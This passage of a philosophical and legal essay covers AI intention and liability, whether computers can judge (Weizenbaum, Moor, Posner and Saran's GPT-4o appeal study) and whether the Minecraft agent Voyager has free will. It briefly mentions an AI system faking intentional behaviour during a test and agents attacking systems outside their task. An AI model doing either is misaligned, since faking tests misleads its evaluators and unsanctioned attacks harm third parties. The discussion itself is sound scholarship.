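Judges also attribute states of mind without claiming that anyone actually had them. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, an American case from 1954, a man who had signed an agreement to sell his farm said that he had been joking. The court held him to the sale, whatever he had privately intended, because his words and conduct had given the buyer good reason to think he was serious.

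Courts go further with companies. They can treat an employee's intention as the company's, or add together what several employees knew. Suppose one clerk knows that a tank contains poison and another knows that the tank leaks into a river. No one at the company knows that poison is leaking into the river, but a court might hold that the company knows. Gervais and Nay call this an explicit legal fiction, which courts justify by the need to hold powerful organisations to account. Christian List thinks companies really are intentional agents, but a court can add up the clerks' knowledge without agreeing with him.

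### Risky agents without intentions

A company would have a reason to replace an employee with a program if doing so let it avoid a rule that requires proof of intention. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, propose holding the people who design, run and use AI to objective standards, usually reasonable care, whatever their intentions. They argue that nobody should owe less care because an AI agent did the work.

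Suppose someone asks a language model what crimes her neighbour has committed, and it invents several. An American public figure who sues for defamation must show that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was true. Ayres and Balkin think it makes no sense to ask this about the model. They compare the model to a badly designed product, and would ask whether its designers chose the training material carefully, tested the model and filtered out harmful answers. A user who publishes the list has intentions, so the ordinary rules would apply to her, and she would also have a duty to check what the model wrote.

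Ayres and Balkin's argument depends on why courts sometimes require proof of a person's state of mind. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, the US Supreme Court held that to convict someone of making threats online, the state must show at least that he consciously ignored a substantial risk that people would take his words as threats. The Court reasoned that a stricter rule would deter others from saying things they were entitled to say. Ayres and Balkin reply that today's programs have no liberty to protect and cannot be frightened into silence.

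But fear of lawsuits can deter the people who build programs. A company might train its model never to discuss crime, which would also deprive users of accurate information. Ayres and Balkin consider listeners' rights but deny that these justify asking about a program's state of mind. They also favour a negligence standard because it is flexible enough to allow useful innovation.

Despite their title, they also want the law to presume that AI programs intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what they do. The two positions are consistent, because a presumption can be useful without being true. But the presumption is wider than the rule for Bob, who has to know that a result is substantially certain. A model that accurately summarises a news report about a fraud will foreseeably damage someone's reputation, and the presumption would treat that damage as intended. A judge who adopted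 it would therefore learn nothing about what the model was aiming at.

### Five factors

Gervais and Nay think that courts should sometimes treat what an AI system does as intentional, but should hold a person or firm responsible for it. They propose that judges consider five factors:

- **Autonomy and initiative:** how far the system's behaviour went beyond what people had told it to do.
- **Goal persistence:** whether it kept pursuing an objective when it met obstacles.
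- **Inducement of reliance:** whether its designers made it seem trustworthy or caring.
- **Opacity:** whether anyone can explain or reconstruct what it did.
- **Deployment context:** whether it worked in a risky field such as finance or health care, or with vulnerable people such as children.

Autonomy and opacity would give a court little reason to treat the behaviour of B2C2's program as intentional, since Boonen had written the price into it and could explain it. But the program worked in finance and was built to keep making offers when the market dried up, which might count as persistence. The factors have no weights, so two judges could agree about each of them and still reach different verdicts. Gervais and Nay would also allow one court to treat a system's behaviour as intentional in a claim for compensation and another to refuse to in a criminal trial.

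The evidence about persistence comes from 50 trials in which an agent had to set up a small web server while the software environment kept failing, for instance because files were missing or permissions were wrong. The agent sometimes gave up, but it never switched to a different goal. This is weak evidence of purpose, because the agent had only one instruction, and a thermostat never switches goals either. The agent also changed its methods, at times rewriting the program in another language. This is stronger evidence, because a thermostat cannot change its methods.

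Persistence and autonomy have something to do with intention, but opacity and context do not. If nobody can explain a system's behaviour, it is harder to tell what the system was aiming at. Yet Gervais and Nay count this in favour of treating the behaviour as intentional, because they worry that the injured person could otherwise never prove a claim. On their view, the same chatbot giving the same replies would also be more likely to count as acting intentionally in a school than in an office. These are sensible reasons for making someone pay, but they are not evidence of what the chatbot intended.

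For criminal law, Gervais and Nay prefer to ask whether people were reckless in releasing a system they knew was unpredictable. They reject proposals to make AI systems legal persons, partly because this could shift blame away from the people in control. Shruti Rajagopalan, in an abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), adds a historical reason to doubt such proposals. Nonhuman legal persons, including companies, Hindu idols and rivers, have always acted through human officeholders whom the law could question, prosecute and replace. An AI agent acts for itself in practice, and sometimes has no such officeholder.

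### A score for intentionality

The score that Chiappetta and Mahari propose, the Functional Intentionality Test, is meant for use before anything goes wrong. It is the average of a system's ratings, each out of 4, for purpose (P), foresight (F), volition (V), temporal commitment (T) and coherence (C):

score = (P + F + V + T + C) / 5

A system with an average below 1 is at level 0. Level 1 begins at an average of 1, level 2 at 2, level 3 at 3 and level 4 at 3.6. The higher the level, the more human oversight the system should have.

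Chiappetta and Mahari did not rate each dimension for their contract-drafting program, which scored about 3.0. An evaluator might give it 4 for purpose, 3 for foresight, 2 for volition, 3 for temporal commitment and 3 for coherence. The average would be 15 / 5 = 3.0, which is level 3. If the law firm erased the program's memory between drafts, its rating for temporal commitment might fall to 1. The average would then be 13 / 5 = 2.6, which is level 2. Chiappetta and Mahari want developers to make such changes deliberately and to avoid building systems at the highest levels by default.

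A small change in scoring can change a program's level. If a second evaluator gave the original program 2 for foresight instead of 3, its average would be 2.8 and it would also drop to level 2. A system that scored 0 for foresight and 4 for everything else would average 3.2, more than the contract program, even though it never anticipated any harm it might do. Chiappetta and Mahari have also not yet validated the test or shown that evaluators would agree with one another, and they warn that a system might fake intentional behaviour during a test.

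The dimensions are still closer than the five legal factors to what philosophers mean by intention. Temporal commitment resembles Bratman's requirement that a planner keep to a plan, and coherence resembles his requirement that means fit ends. A reliable version of the test could give some evidence about intention, though the separate ratings would be more informative than their average.

### "The AI did it" as a defence

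A California statute, AB 316, became law in October 2025. According to the law firm Jones Walker, writing on the legal news site Mondaq, it bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a civil claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the AI did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that the injured person was partly at fault.

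In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal rejected an airline's argument that its website's chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own statements. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida considered a lawsuit over the death of a 14-year-old who had used a chatbot. It let several claims proceed, based on the product's design, its humanlike features and the harm its makers could have foreseen. This early ruling did not decide who was right, and the court did not need to decide whether the chatbot had intentions.

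AB 316 leaves arguments about foreseeability open, so instead of claiming that its agent acted on its own, a company could argue that nobody could have predicted what the agent would do. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* predicts that developers will make this argument when a harm comes about in a novel or obscure way, and argues that accepting it would put responsibility in the wrong place. The Singapore Court of Appeal answered a similar worry by saying that programmers don't have to be prophets. The court considered whether they knew about a type of mistake, and didn't require them to know its exact details. By the same reasoning, a developer could foresee that agents with hacking skills may attack systems outside their task, even without foreseeing which company they will break into or how.

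### Two copies of one program

Records collected for a trial can be good evidence about a program's aims. Logs and test results might show that a trading network raised its prices only when an exchange was broken, and not when offers were scarce for some other reason. That would suggest that its behaviour depended on the breakdown, regardless of who had to pay for the trades. But a verdict also depends on facts about people.

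Suppose two companies had each run an identical copy of Boonen's program on Quoine's exchange, and each copy had sold ether for 10 bitcoin that night. The first company knew nothing until the morning. An employee of the second had heard on 18 April that Quoine's market-making program had failed, realised that customers might soon buy at absurd prices by mistake, and left the copy running to profit from them. On the majority's approach, the second company knew about the mistake and the first did not. But the two copies had the same code, received the same information and did the same thing. They must have had the same intentions, if they had any, so the different findings cannot be about the programs.

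## A computer proposed as a judge

The judges in the Quoine case assumed that B2C2's trading program knew nothing, so they asked what its programmer knew. More than forty years earlier, two computer scientists argued over whether a program could do a judge's job.

Joseph Weizenbaum, who taught at MIT, was well known for ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning people's sentences into questions. He was startled by how quickly people became emotionally involved with it. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he recalls that John McCarthy, who later ascribed beliefs to thermostats, asked what judges know that we cannot tell a computer. McCarthy answered "nothing", and Weizenbaum called even asking the question a "monstrous obscenity".

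### Deciding and choosing

According to Just Tech's summary, Weizenbaum's *Computer Power and Human Reason* distinguishes deciding from choosing. He held that deciding is a computation, which someone can eventually program, while choosing comes from judgment, which can include non-mathematical factors such as emotions.

Suppose a judge has to rule on which of two parents a child will live with. A program could score each home for income, space and distance from school, and name the parent with the higher total. In Weizenbaum's terms, the program would have decided. The judge may also notice that the child's grandmother, who has looked after him since he was two, lives with the poorer parent. The judge then has to work out how much this matters for this child. A programmer can add grandmothers to the factors the program scores, but only after someone has seen that they matter.

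Weizenbaum would not call the program's result a judgment. *Judging Computation* (Berry, 2024) quotes his description of a computer's decision as "nothing more than a determined calculation", a logical process with only one possible outcome. People can also fail to judge. *The Limits of Computation* (Berry, 2023) notes that Weizenbaum quoted Hannah Arendt's complaint that American policymakers who prided themselves on being rational "did not judge; they calculated".

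### Whether they can and whether they should

Weizenbaum claimed that computers do not judge and that people should not give them a judge's work. Either claim could be true without the other. A computer that only calculates might be acceptable for deciding parking fines, and there might be reasons to keep a computer out of court even if it judged as well as anyone.

In his book, he accepts that computers can make judicial decisions and may even get some right, "but always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept". He also makes a milder argument, that people should not now give computers tasks that demand wisdom because nobody yet knows how to make them wise. Building a wise computer would defeat only the milder argument.

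McCarthy wrote a hostile review, and Weizenbaum (1976), in *A Response to John McCarthy*, defended the stronger argument. He saw no way to put a limit on how intelligent a computer could become, but argued that its intelligence would always be alien to some human affairs because it would learn from a different experience of the world. Two days later, McCarthy (1976), in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, answered that people who can neither see nor hear develop views of the world surprisingly like everyone else's. This example shows that someone can understand human life without sight or hearing, but such a person still gets hungry, fears pain and grows up among other people, so it doesn't show that a computer could do so without those experiences.

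Weizenbaum also had an objection that would apply even to a computer that understood people well. He feared that patients who received psychotherapy from a computer would come to see themselves as mere objects, even if their symptoms improved. Lobotomy also "cures" some disorders, he wrote, but also does harm. McCarthy preferred to say that destroying essential parts of a personality does not cure anyone. He thought it too early to build a computer psychotherapist, but asked what would be immoral about trying if researchers tested it for side effects as they would a medicine. Such tests could detect harm to the patients, but they could not measure the effect on a whole culture's idea of what a human being is, which worried Weizenbaum most. The same worry applies to a court in which machines pass sentence.

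### Moor's reply

The philosopher James Moor thought that much of this argument could not be settled in advance. In *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979), he distinguishes two senses of making a decision. In the narrow sense, deciding is only selecting something, such as a card in a card trick. In the broad sense, it includes first investigating and evaluating the options. Moor argues that Arthur Samuel's checkers program made decisions in the broad sense, since it looked ahead, scored positions and improved its scoring with experience. The program need not have been conscious of deciding, because drivers also make complex decisions in heavy traffic while thinking about something else.

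Samuel's program evaluated its options before selecting one, so computers can do more than select at random. But this does not show that the program chose in Weizenbaum's sense, because a route planner also evaluates its options before selecting one.

Moor mainly argues that how well a computer makes decisions is an empirical question. We can count successes where standards are clear, as in betting on horses. But when standards are fuzzy, as when a professor grades essays, there may be no agreed list of right answers, so we have to examine the reasons as well. A judge's work is often like this. Moor's example of a computer that could explain its conclusions was MYCIN, a medical program with more than 200 rules that recommended drugs for bacterial infections. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found its recommendations acceptable in 75% of cases.

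Moor therefore asks what Weizenbaum meant by the "bases" of a computer's decisions. If he meant its internal workings, it is hard to see why they must be unacceptable when the results are good. If he meant the justifications it could offer, a computer might one day give excellent ones, such as detailed precedents or a superb theory of justice. Moor doesn't predict this, but he denies that it is impossible.

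Language models strengthen this reply in one way and weaken it in another. They can now produce legal opinions that read well, as Moor thought conceivable. But MYCIN's explanations came from the same rules that produced its recommendations, so a doctor who checked the explanation was checking the reasoning. A language model can answer (A) because the earlier answers were all (A), then justify its choice with a paragraph about the rules of football. A well-argued opinion from such a model shows that it can argue well, but finding out what the ruling depended on requires changing the facts of the case and seeing whether the ruling changes.

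Moor did set one limit, that computers should never decide what our basic goals and values should be or which of them take priority, because we use these to evaluate every other decision and want computers to work for our ends. He rejected three simpler limits, which would have barred computers from making decisions that people want to make, decisions that people make better, and decisions that people cannot override. If accidents soared whenever passengers overrode self-driving cars, for instance, there would be a good case for preventing passengers from doing so.

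Moor thought this would exclude very little, since people rarely change their basic values, but in a courtroom it might exclude a great deal. A judge sentencing a mother for theft may have to weigh mercy towards her children against treating her like other thieves. Moor could say that the law has already set the priorities and the judge only applies them. That is true in some cases, but in others the law leaves the weighing to the judge.

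### The sheep and the wolf

In the *Summa Theologiae*, written in the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas explains what makes a judgment free by comparing a stone, a sheep and a person. The stone falls without judging anything. The sheep sees a wolf and judges that it should flee, but this is a natural judgment made by instinct. A person also judges that something should be sought or avoided, but she does so by using her reason to compare things. In practical matters, she can find arguments for opposite conclusions, so Aquinas holds that her judgment is free and could have gone the other way.

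Free judgment must involve more than comparing options, since a chess program compares thousands of positions. The program's rule fixes in advance what the comparison is about and what settles it. Adding chance would not help, because Aquinas would not have called a judge's coin toss a free judgment. He describes someone who sees reasons on both sides and decides how much they count in the particular case. He thought this freedom was limited, because people cannot help wanting happiness and choose only what leads to it. On his view, then, a machine's lack of choice about its ultimate end would not be enough to class it with sheep, which judge by instinct.

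### Reckoning

The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith gave a newer version of Weizenbaum's distinction in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He calls what computers do "reckoning", which is calculation with representations, and says they can far surpass people at it. Judgment, as he defines it, is deliberate thought that fits the situation and rests on ethical commitment and responsibility. Someone who judges knows that her representation of the world differs from the world itself, and she cares whether she has got the world right.

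If a defendant's file gave his age as 34 but the person in the dock looked about 14, a judge would stop the hearing, whereas a program that calculates sentences from files would return an adult sentence. A programmer could add a camera that estimates ages and an instruction to stop when the two ages differ, but Smith would say that the program is now comparing two representations and still has no stake in which is true. He takes up a remark by John Haugeland, Dennett's co-author, that computers don't "give a damn".

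One could object that the judge also has only two representations, the file and what she sees. Smith's best answer is that she then asks for a birth certificate, telephones a school and doubts her own eyesight, because a child might go to an adult prison. This makes his distinction partly testable, since we can check whether a program keeps looking for its own mistakes in situations its designers never listed. Smith thinks the methods behind present AI, however impressive, do not lead to judgment, but he does not rule out that some machine could pass this test.

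### The words change places

In June 2024, Pope Francis spoke about AI to the leaders of the G7, a group of large industrial democracies. He said that a machine can make a technical choice among possibilities, using either definite criteria or statistical inference. People, he said, can both choose and decide, and a decision requires practical evaluation.

Weizenbaum and Francis drew much the same distinction between selection by a set procedure, which they allowed machines, and judgment, which they reserved for people. Weizenbaum called the first deciding and the second choosing, while Francis used the two words the other way round. So when engineers say that a program "chose" or "decided", we can't tell from the verb whether they mean selection by a set procedure or judgment.

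Francis also talked about courts, where some judges decide whether a prisoner may serve his sentence at home with the help of programs that predict whether he will reoffend. Francis warned that the data may contain prejudices, and that people can surprise us in ways that a machine cannot take into account. The second warning needs qualifying, because a predicted 30% chance of reoffending leaves open the possibility that the prisoner will behave well. But the figure describes people with similar records, and the prisoner can reasonably want someone to consider whether he is different from them.

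*Antiqua et Nova*, a note that two Vatican departments published in January 2025, distinguishes humans from machines by their responsibility. It holds that only humans are moral agents, who make decisions freely and accept the consequences.

### An appeal put to GPT-4o

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, compared a computer with judges on the same case, which none of these writers had done. They used an experiment that Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had designed and that 31 US federal judges had already taken. The case was a simulated appeal in a war crimes prosecution, adapted from a real one at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Its four versions varied whether the defendant appeared sympathetic or unsympathetic and whether the lower court's decision followed or departed from precedent (earlier rulings on the same point).

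The defendant's character influenced the judges and precedent had less effect on them, although only precedent would have mattered if they had been strictly following the law. Precedent strongly affected the rulings of OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model the company has since replaced, while sympathy did not affect them. Law students who had taken part in the same experiment also followed precedent.

With 31 judges split across four versions, each version had only about eight judges, so the size of sympathy's effect is uncertain. Posner later said that sympathy influenced judges "at the margins".

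The researchers then tried to make the model rule more like the judges. Posner and Saran's *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025) reports that they asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and even told it to consider sympathy. The model mentioned the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

Their second study, *Silicon Formalism*, used another case that federal judges had already decided. It compared GPT-5 with 61 judges, according to Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*. In the case, a driver gives a friend a lift and has an accident that injures the friend, and the judge must decide which jurisdiction's law applies. The study varied where the accident happened, how sympathetic the parties were, and whether the law on this point was a rule (such as applying the law of the place where the accident happened)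 or a standard (such as applying the law of the place with the closest connection to the dispute). GPT-5 followed the law every time. The judges reached inconsistent results and occasionally made factual or legal errors, according to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, an account of a lecture Posner gave in April 2026.

This result extends the first to another area of law but does not independently confirm it, because the same two researchers tested another model from the same company. They also count every departure from the law as an error, though they accept that a judge who departs from a standard may be using the discretion it gives her. The comparison of consistency is not quite fair either, because it sets 61 different judges against repeated runs of GPT-5, which are more like asking one judge the same question many times. Runs of several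 models from different companies would be a better comparison.

### A lack of judgment or a legal philosophy

A formalist judge applies the rules strictly. Legal realists point out that judges also respond to fairness, sympathy and the likely consequences, and some of them think judges should. GPT-4o ruled like a formalist. Some people would call this a failure of judgment, but plenty of human lawyers defend formalism, partly because they think it unjust for a likeable defendant to get a better result than an unpleasant one.

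The published summary of the first study goes further: it attributes the model's formalism to its architecture and suggests that judging may need a human form of judgment that AI "by its nature" cannot replicate. Claude, another language model, wrote the summary, and Posner and Saran edited it lightly. Their experiment cannot support either claim, because a model with the same architecture but different training might rule differently. In the paper itself, Posner and Saran conclude more cautiously that whether the model was a better or worse judge may depend on unsettled questions in legal philosophy.

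Posner asks whether anyone would want law students as judges. Most people would not, but students lack many things besides a readiness to depart from precedent, such as practice in running a trial and recognising a lying witness. The comparison doesn't by itself show that their formalism is part of what makes them unsuitable.

The judges' sympathy is not clearly a sign of judgment either. If the defendant's accent had influenced them in the same way, nobody would have called it wisdom. A judge who never noticed her sympathy for the defendant would be closer to Aquinas's sheep, which responds to the wolf without asking whether it should. A judge who noticed her sympathy and asked whether it ought to count would be judging freely, whatever she concluded. The experiment recorded how the judges ruled in each version, and rulings alone are not enough to distinguish these kinds of judge.

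Posner offers an explanation of the model's formalism based on its training data. Language models learn about law largely from published opinions, in which judges rarely write that they ruled for someone because they felt sorry for him. He calls what they do write the "official story". A model that has learned to continue such texts will reproduce the official story, and may follow it more faithfully than the judges who wrote it. On this explanation, GPT-4o didn't adopt formalism as a legal philosophy, just as the coin-runner didn't decide to prefer the end of the level.

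Researchers could look for judgment in cases where applying a rule would defeat its purpose. Suppose a by-law bans engines on a lake to protect swimmers, and a man starts his motor to reach a drowning swimmer. A thoughtful formalist can acquit him by appealing to the by-law's purpose, without relying on sympathy. The researchers would then have to change the purpose but keep the wording. If the by-law existed to keep fuel out of drinking water, the rescue would go against its purpose as well as its wording, and acquitting him would need a different reason. A model that took this difference into account in many unfamiliar cases would be doing more than applying a rule's wording. If it could also explain when a rule should be applied strictly despite an unjust result, and applied that view consistently as the facts changed, it could fairly be said to have something like a legal philosophy.

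### Who tosses the coin

Even if a model passed such tests, that would not refute Weizenbaum's second claim, made in 1972, that when no human is responsible for a machine's output, there is nothing left to challenge. Moor was more optimistic about computers but agreed that they are not legally or morally responsible for their decisions, so people must keep asking how competent computers are and why it is better to use them.

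This matters most to Posner in cases that could go either way. He said in his lecture, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it". Weizenbaum had complained that computers flip coins in more sophisticated ways than people can. Neither man's point depends on the computer getting the case wrong, since a close case may have no single right answer.

Judges already use language models as assistants. University of Chicago Law School reports surveys in which a majority of federal judges said they use AI tools in some way. One appellate judge asked a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy, and said so in his opinion, although the answer did not decide the case. The American Arbitration Association, which resolves disputes outside the courts, has developed an AI platform for this work.

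The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026) quotes a federal appeals court's response to a trial judge who had told the Wall Street Journal how he used AI in a case about Texas election law. The court expressed unease, repeating a senator's warning that AI "must not be a substitute for legal judgment".

A human signature on the opinion lets the losing side appeal a person's decision and hold that person responsible, but it does not guarantee that anyone judged the case. If a judge signs a language model's draft and would have signed the opposite ruling just as readily, she is responsible for the result even though she did not weigh it.

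## A Minecraft agent that sets its own tasks

In the cases so far, researchers supplied the task. Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o an appeal to decide, and Liu and Gabriel gave their agents a week of errands. A program that decided for itself what to do next might come closer to choosing freely. Voyager, a 2023 program that plays the video game Minecraft, proposes its own tasks, and the Finnish philosopher Frank Martela has argued that it has a kind of free will.

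### How Voyager works

Minecraft puts players in a large landscape made of blocks and gives them no set goal. Most begin by cutting down trees, then work their way up from wooden tools through stone and iron to diamond. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Voyager*, built an agent for this game around GPT-4. They did not train GPT-4 any further. Instead, a program sends it text and uses its replies:

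1. The program describes the character's situation, such as what it is carrying and which blocks and creatures are nearby, and lists the tasks it has completed or failed. GPT-4 reasons about this and proposes one new task.
2. In a separate request, GPT-4 writes code to carry out the task. The program shows it up to five relevant pieces of code that worked before.
3. The program runs the code in the game and reports what happened. When GPT-4 tried to make an acacia axe, for example, an error message said that there was no such item, and it rewrote the code to make a wooden one.
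4. Another copy of GPT-4 checks whether the character has completed the task and, if not, suggests what to change.
5. If the task succeeded, the program saves the code in a "skill library". After four failed rounds it records a failure. Either way, it then asks for the next task.

In 160 rounds of prompting, Voyager obtained 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as the agents the researchers compared it with. It was the only one to make a diamond tool, though in just one of three runs. The comparison somewhat favors Voyager, because the other agents were developed for text tasks and the researchers had to adapt them to Minecraft.

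### The tasks it sets and the aim it was given

Voyager has no prewritten list of tasks, but each request to GPT-4 for a new task states the overall aim, which is to "discover as many diverse things as possible" and become the world's best Minecraft player. The instructions add that a task should be novel, interesting and not too hard. They forbid building or digging a shelter, even at night, because the player wants to explore. They also forbid planting, building and trading, because the program reads the game as text and could not check the results. Voyager therefore can't choose to keep a garden, as a human player could. *VoyagerVision* (2025), which describes a successor, notes that the instructions steer Voyager towards collecting resources, from wood to diamond.

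The wording even presents the aim as somebody else's. It calls GPT-4 a helpful assistant and a mentor, and the "ultimate goal" belongs to the "I" GPT-4 advises.

Suppose an employer pays the driver to visit as many different beaches as she can this summer and lets her pick one each Saturday. She picks the beach, but the employer decided that she would spend her Saturdays visiting beaches. Voyager is in a similar position, except that it can't resign. If a programmer replaced the sentence about discovering things with one about staying close to home, GPT-4 would presumably propose different tasks, and the rest of the program would run as before. Replacing the single line that ranks routes in the route planner would likewise change the routes it picks without affecting how the rest of that program runs.

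Voyager's aim still leaves much more open than the planner's. The planner's aim of a low total travel time ranks every possible route, whereas "discover diverse things" doesn't settle whether to look for cactus or coal, so GPT-4 has to supply a more definite goal. People do something similar when they try to work out what a vague aim, such as having a good retirement, requires. Voyager therefore does more than find means to a fixed end, but it works within limits that it did not set.

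### List's three conditions

List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, proposes that an entity has free will if it meets three conditions:

- **Intentional agency:** it acts in a goal-directed way, based on states such as beliefs and desires.
- **Alternative possibilities:** it sometimes has more than one course of action to choose from.
- **Causal control:** its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

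List chose these conditions to fit the distinctions that judges make, such as between planning a crime and causing harm while sleepwalking. He doesn't require anyone to break the laws of nature, or to control everything that shaped their character. To test whether a system meets the conditions, he asks whether we can adequately explain and predict its behaviour without treating it as an agent that makes choices. If we can't, it has free will in a practical sense.

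In *Artificial intelligence and free will*, Martela (2025) applies these conditions to agents that combine a language model with memory, planning and a way to act. He calls this "functional free will" because he judges it by observing how an agent behaves. According to The Debrief, he found that Voyager and an imagined drone called Spitenik meet all three conditions. He concludes that "we need to assume they have free will" to understand such agents and predict their behavior.

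### Is it necessary to treat Voyager as an agent?

Voyager arguably has goals and information in List's sense. The task text represents something for the character to achieve, the inventory represents what the character has, and both affect the code. List acknowledges the objection that language models may give inconsistent answers and have no stable beliefs. He cites Levinstein and Herrmann's reply that representing the world accurately can help a model predict text, so training may produce beliefs as a by-product. Whether training has produced beliefs in a given model is largely an empirical question.

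Showing that we have to treat Voyager as an agent is harder. If the character is carrying raw iron, coal and a furnace, an observer who knows the aim can guess that GPT-4 will suggest smelting the iron. Nobody could predict that by doing GPT-4's calculations by hand. But people also predict a chess computer's moves from its goals, and List denies that it has free will because a rule that takes each position to the next explains its moves just as well. He expects explanations based on such rules to fail for a sufficiently complex system.

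This makes free will depend on how much calculation people can follow. If researchers found a short, accurate account of how GPT-4 picks tasks, Voyager would lose its free will even though nothing in it had changed. List could borrow Dennett's answer, that a pattern of goals and choices is real even if somebody can predict the behaviour another way. But he would then have trouble excluding the chess computer, whose play also shows such a pattern. In a footnote, he mentions the related worry that the supposedly mechanical rule may not have eliminated choice if it still has to refer to the function that scores moves.

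List treats the whole system as the agent and attributes free will to it, just as we attribute free will to a person and not to her brain. In Voyager's case the system includes the skill library, which the researchers also gave to another agent, AutoGPT. AutoGPT failed all 12 attempts at four new tasks without the library, and succeeded in four of 12 with it. One agent's experience can therefore become part of another more directly than is possible between people. But sharing a library needn't make it unclear which agent is acting, just as a cook who uses a friend's recipe book is still the one cooking.

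### Running it again

We can rerun a program to see whether it could have done otherwise. A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects GPT-4's choice of words. Wang and colleagues set it to 0 for writing and checking code, so that GPT-4 always took the most probable next word, and to 0.1 for proposing tasks, to encourage variety. At a temperature T above 0, the program picks a word with a chance proportional to p^(1/T), where p is the probability the model originally gave it.

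Suppose a task depends on one word, and GPT-4 gives "iron" a probability of 0.6 and "coal" 0.4. At a temperature of 0.1, the odds in favour of iron are (0.6 / 0.4)^10, or about 58 to 1. If an experimenter restored the same situation 1,000 times, Voyager would go for coal about 17 times. If she also restored the state of the random number generator, Voyager would in principle do the same thing every time.

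So Voyager could not have done otherwise on a strict reading, which requires everything except the choice to be the same. The 17 trips for coal don't show that it could have, because they depend on a number that has nothing to do with the merits of coal.

List answers that what is possible depends on the level of description. Suppose two exact states of the computer, a and b, both fit the description "has a pickaxe, wants something new, can see coal and iron". They differ only in the order the program lists the nearby blocks. If a always leads to iron and b to coal, each exact state has one possible future, but the description allows two. List thinks the description in terms of beliefs and goals is the one that matters for choice, as long as we need it to explain the system.

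This sense of "possible" is legitimate and common, but weak. The driver's friends, who know nothing about her neurons, may say that she could have gone to either beach. But the description "someone tosses a coin" is also compatible with two outcomes, and nobody thinks that the coin chooses. List can exclude the coin because we don't need to treat it as an agent. He also says that explaining something as an agent already presupposes that it has options. His second condition therefore adds little to his first, and the doubts about whether we have to treat Voyager as an agent apply to both.

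On another common reading, an agent could have done otherwise if different aims or information would have led it to act differently. An experimenter can test this by giving Voyager a different inventory. Voyager would very probably pass this test, but a thermostat would pass the same kind of test.

Nobody can restore the driver to the exact state she was in on Tuesday, so we don't know whether people could do otherwise in the strict sense, and it would be unfair to hold Voyager to a standard that people may also fail. Reruns are more useful for finding out which reasons a choice responds to. Aquinas described a free judge as someone who can see reasons on both sides. An experimenter could add a reason against mining iron, such as a dragon beside it, and then a reason against exploring at all. Voyager might well respond to the first, but its instructions already tell it to explore, so the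 second would probably not change what it does.

### Does the task control the action?

Voyager most plausibly meets the condition of causal control. List requires that the agent would not have acted as it did without the mental state, and that it would still have done so with the same mental state in slightly different circumstances. If GPT-4 had proposed mining coal instead of making a stone shovel, the code would have been different. And when the character was short of sticks for the shovel, GPT-4 added steps to get more planks, make sticks from them and then make the shovel. The goal of having a shovel continued to guide Voyager's actions when circumstances changed, unlike the thought that unnerved Davidson's climber.

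Voyager also avoids an objection that List discusses, that AI systems act only when someone prompts them, because its loop keeps generating new tasks until someone stops it. List compares systems that do wait for prompts to hibernating animals, which are still agents when they wake.

Martela therefore has a fairly good case under List's definition, but it is less clear that the definition captures free choice in the deeper sense. Van Lier, in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, would reserve the word "agent" for something that things can be "up to". Voyager's tasks affect what it does, but they might not be up to Voyager.

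### If everything is determined

Incompatibilists hold that nobody chooses freely if the past and the laws of nature settle everything they do, because nobody controls either. On this view, a Voyager whose random numbers someone has fixed does not choose freely, and neither does the driver if the past and the laws of nature settle what she does. Some incompatibilists accept that people's actions are settled in this way and conclude that no one has free will. Others, called libertarians, hold that people do choose freely and so their actions are not all settled in this way.

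List reports that almost 60% of philosophers in a recent survey were compatibilists, who think that free will can exist in a determined world. The survey doesn't settle the question, but the incompatibilist's argument does not by itself distinguish people from programs. A libertarian who wants to distinguish them has to show that people are undetermined in a way that gives them control, because mere chance in the brain would give people no more control than random numbers give Voyager.

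In 1969, Harry Frankfurt challenged the idea that people are responsible only if they could have done otherwise. In a case like his, a scientist has secretly put a device in a driver's brain that will make her choose the coast if she starts to choose the town. She chooses the coast for her own reasons, so the device never does anything. She could not have chosen the town, yet she seems as responsible for her choice as she would be without the device. If Frankfurt is right, List doesn't need his second condition. Voyager's freedom would depend on how it came to act as it did, and the fact that it would do the same thing again wouldn't by itself make it unfree.

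### Wanting to want something

Frankfurt pointed out in 1971 that people have desires about their desires. An unwilling drug addict wants the drug but also wants this desire not to move him to act, while a willing addict is happy for it to do so. Frankfurt used the word "wanton" for a creature that does not care which of its desires moves it to act, and he thought that small children and animals are wantons. On his account, a wanton still has desires and may be able to reason about how to satisfy them.

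Voyager looks like a wanton. GPT-4 compares possible tasks, but no part of the program assesses whether a desire for novelty should move it. The rule that tasks should not be too hard limits which tasks to pick, but doesn't assess that desire.

An engineer could add another copy of GPT-4 that reviews the aim and could veto it. This would reproduce the structure Frankfurt describes, but the reviewer would also need instructions, and we could still ask why those should count as Voyager's view. Gary Watson raised the same problem for people in 1975. If a desire can fail to be truly mine, a desire about that desire can fail in the same way. Adding levels doesn't solve this, so whether an agent has accepted an aim probably depends less on its number of levels than on what it can do when its aims conflict.

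### Ends that someone implanted

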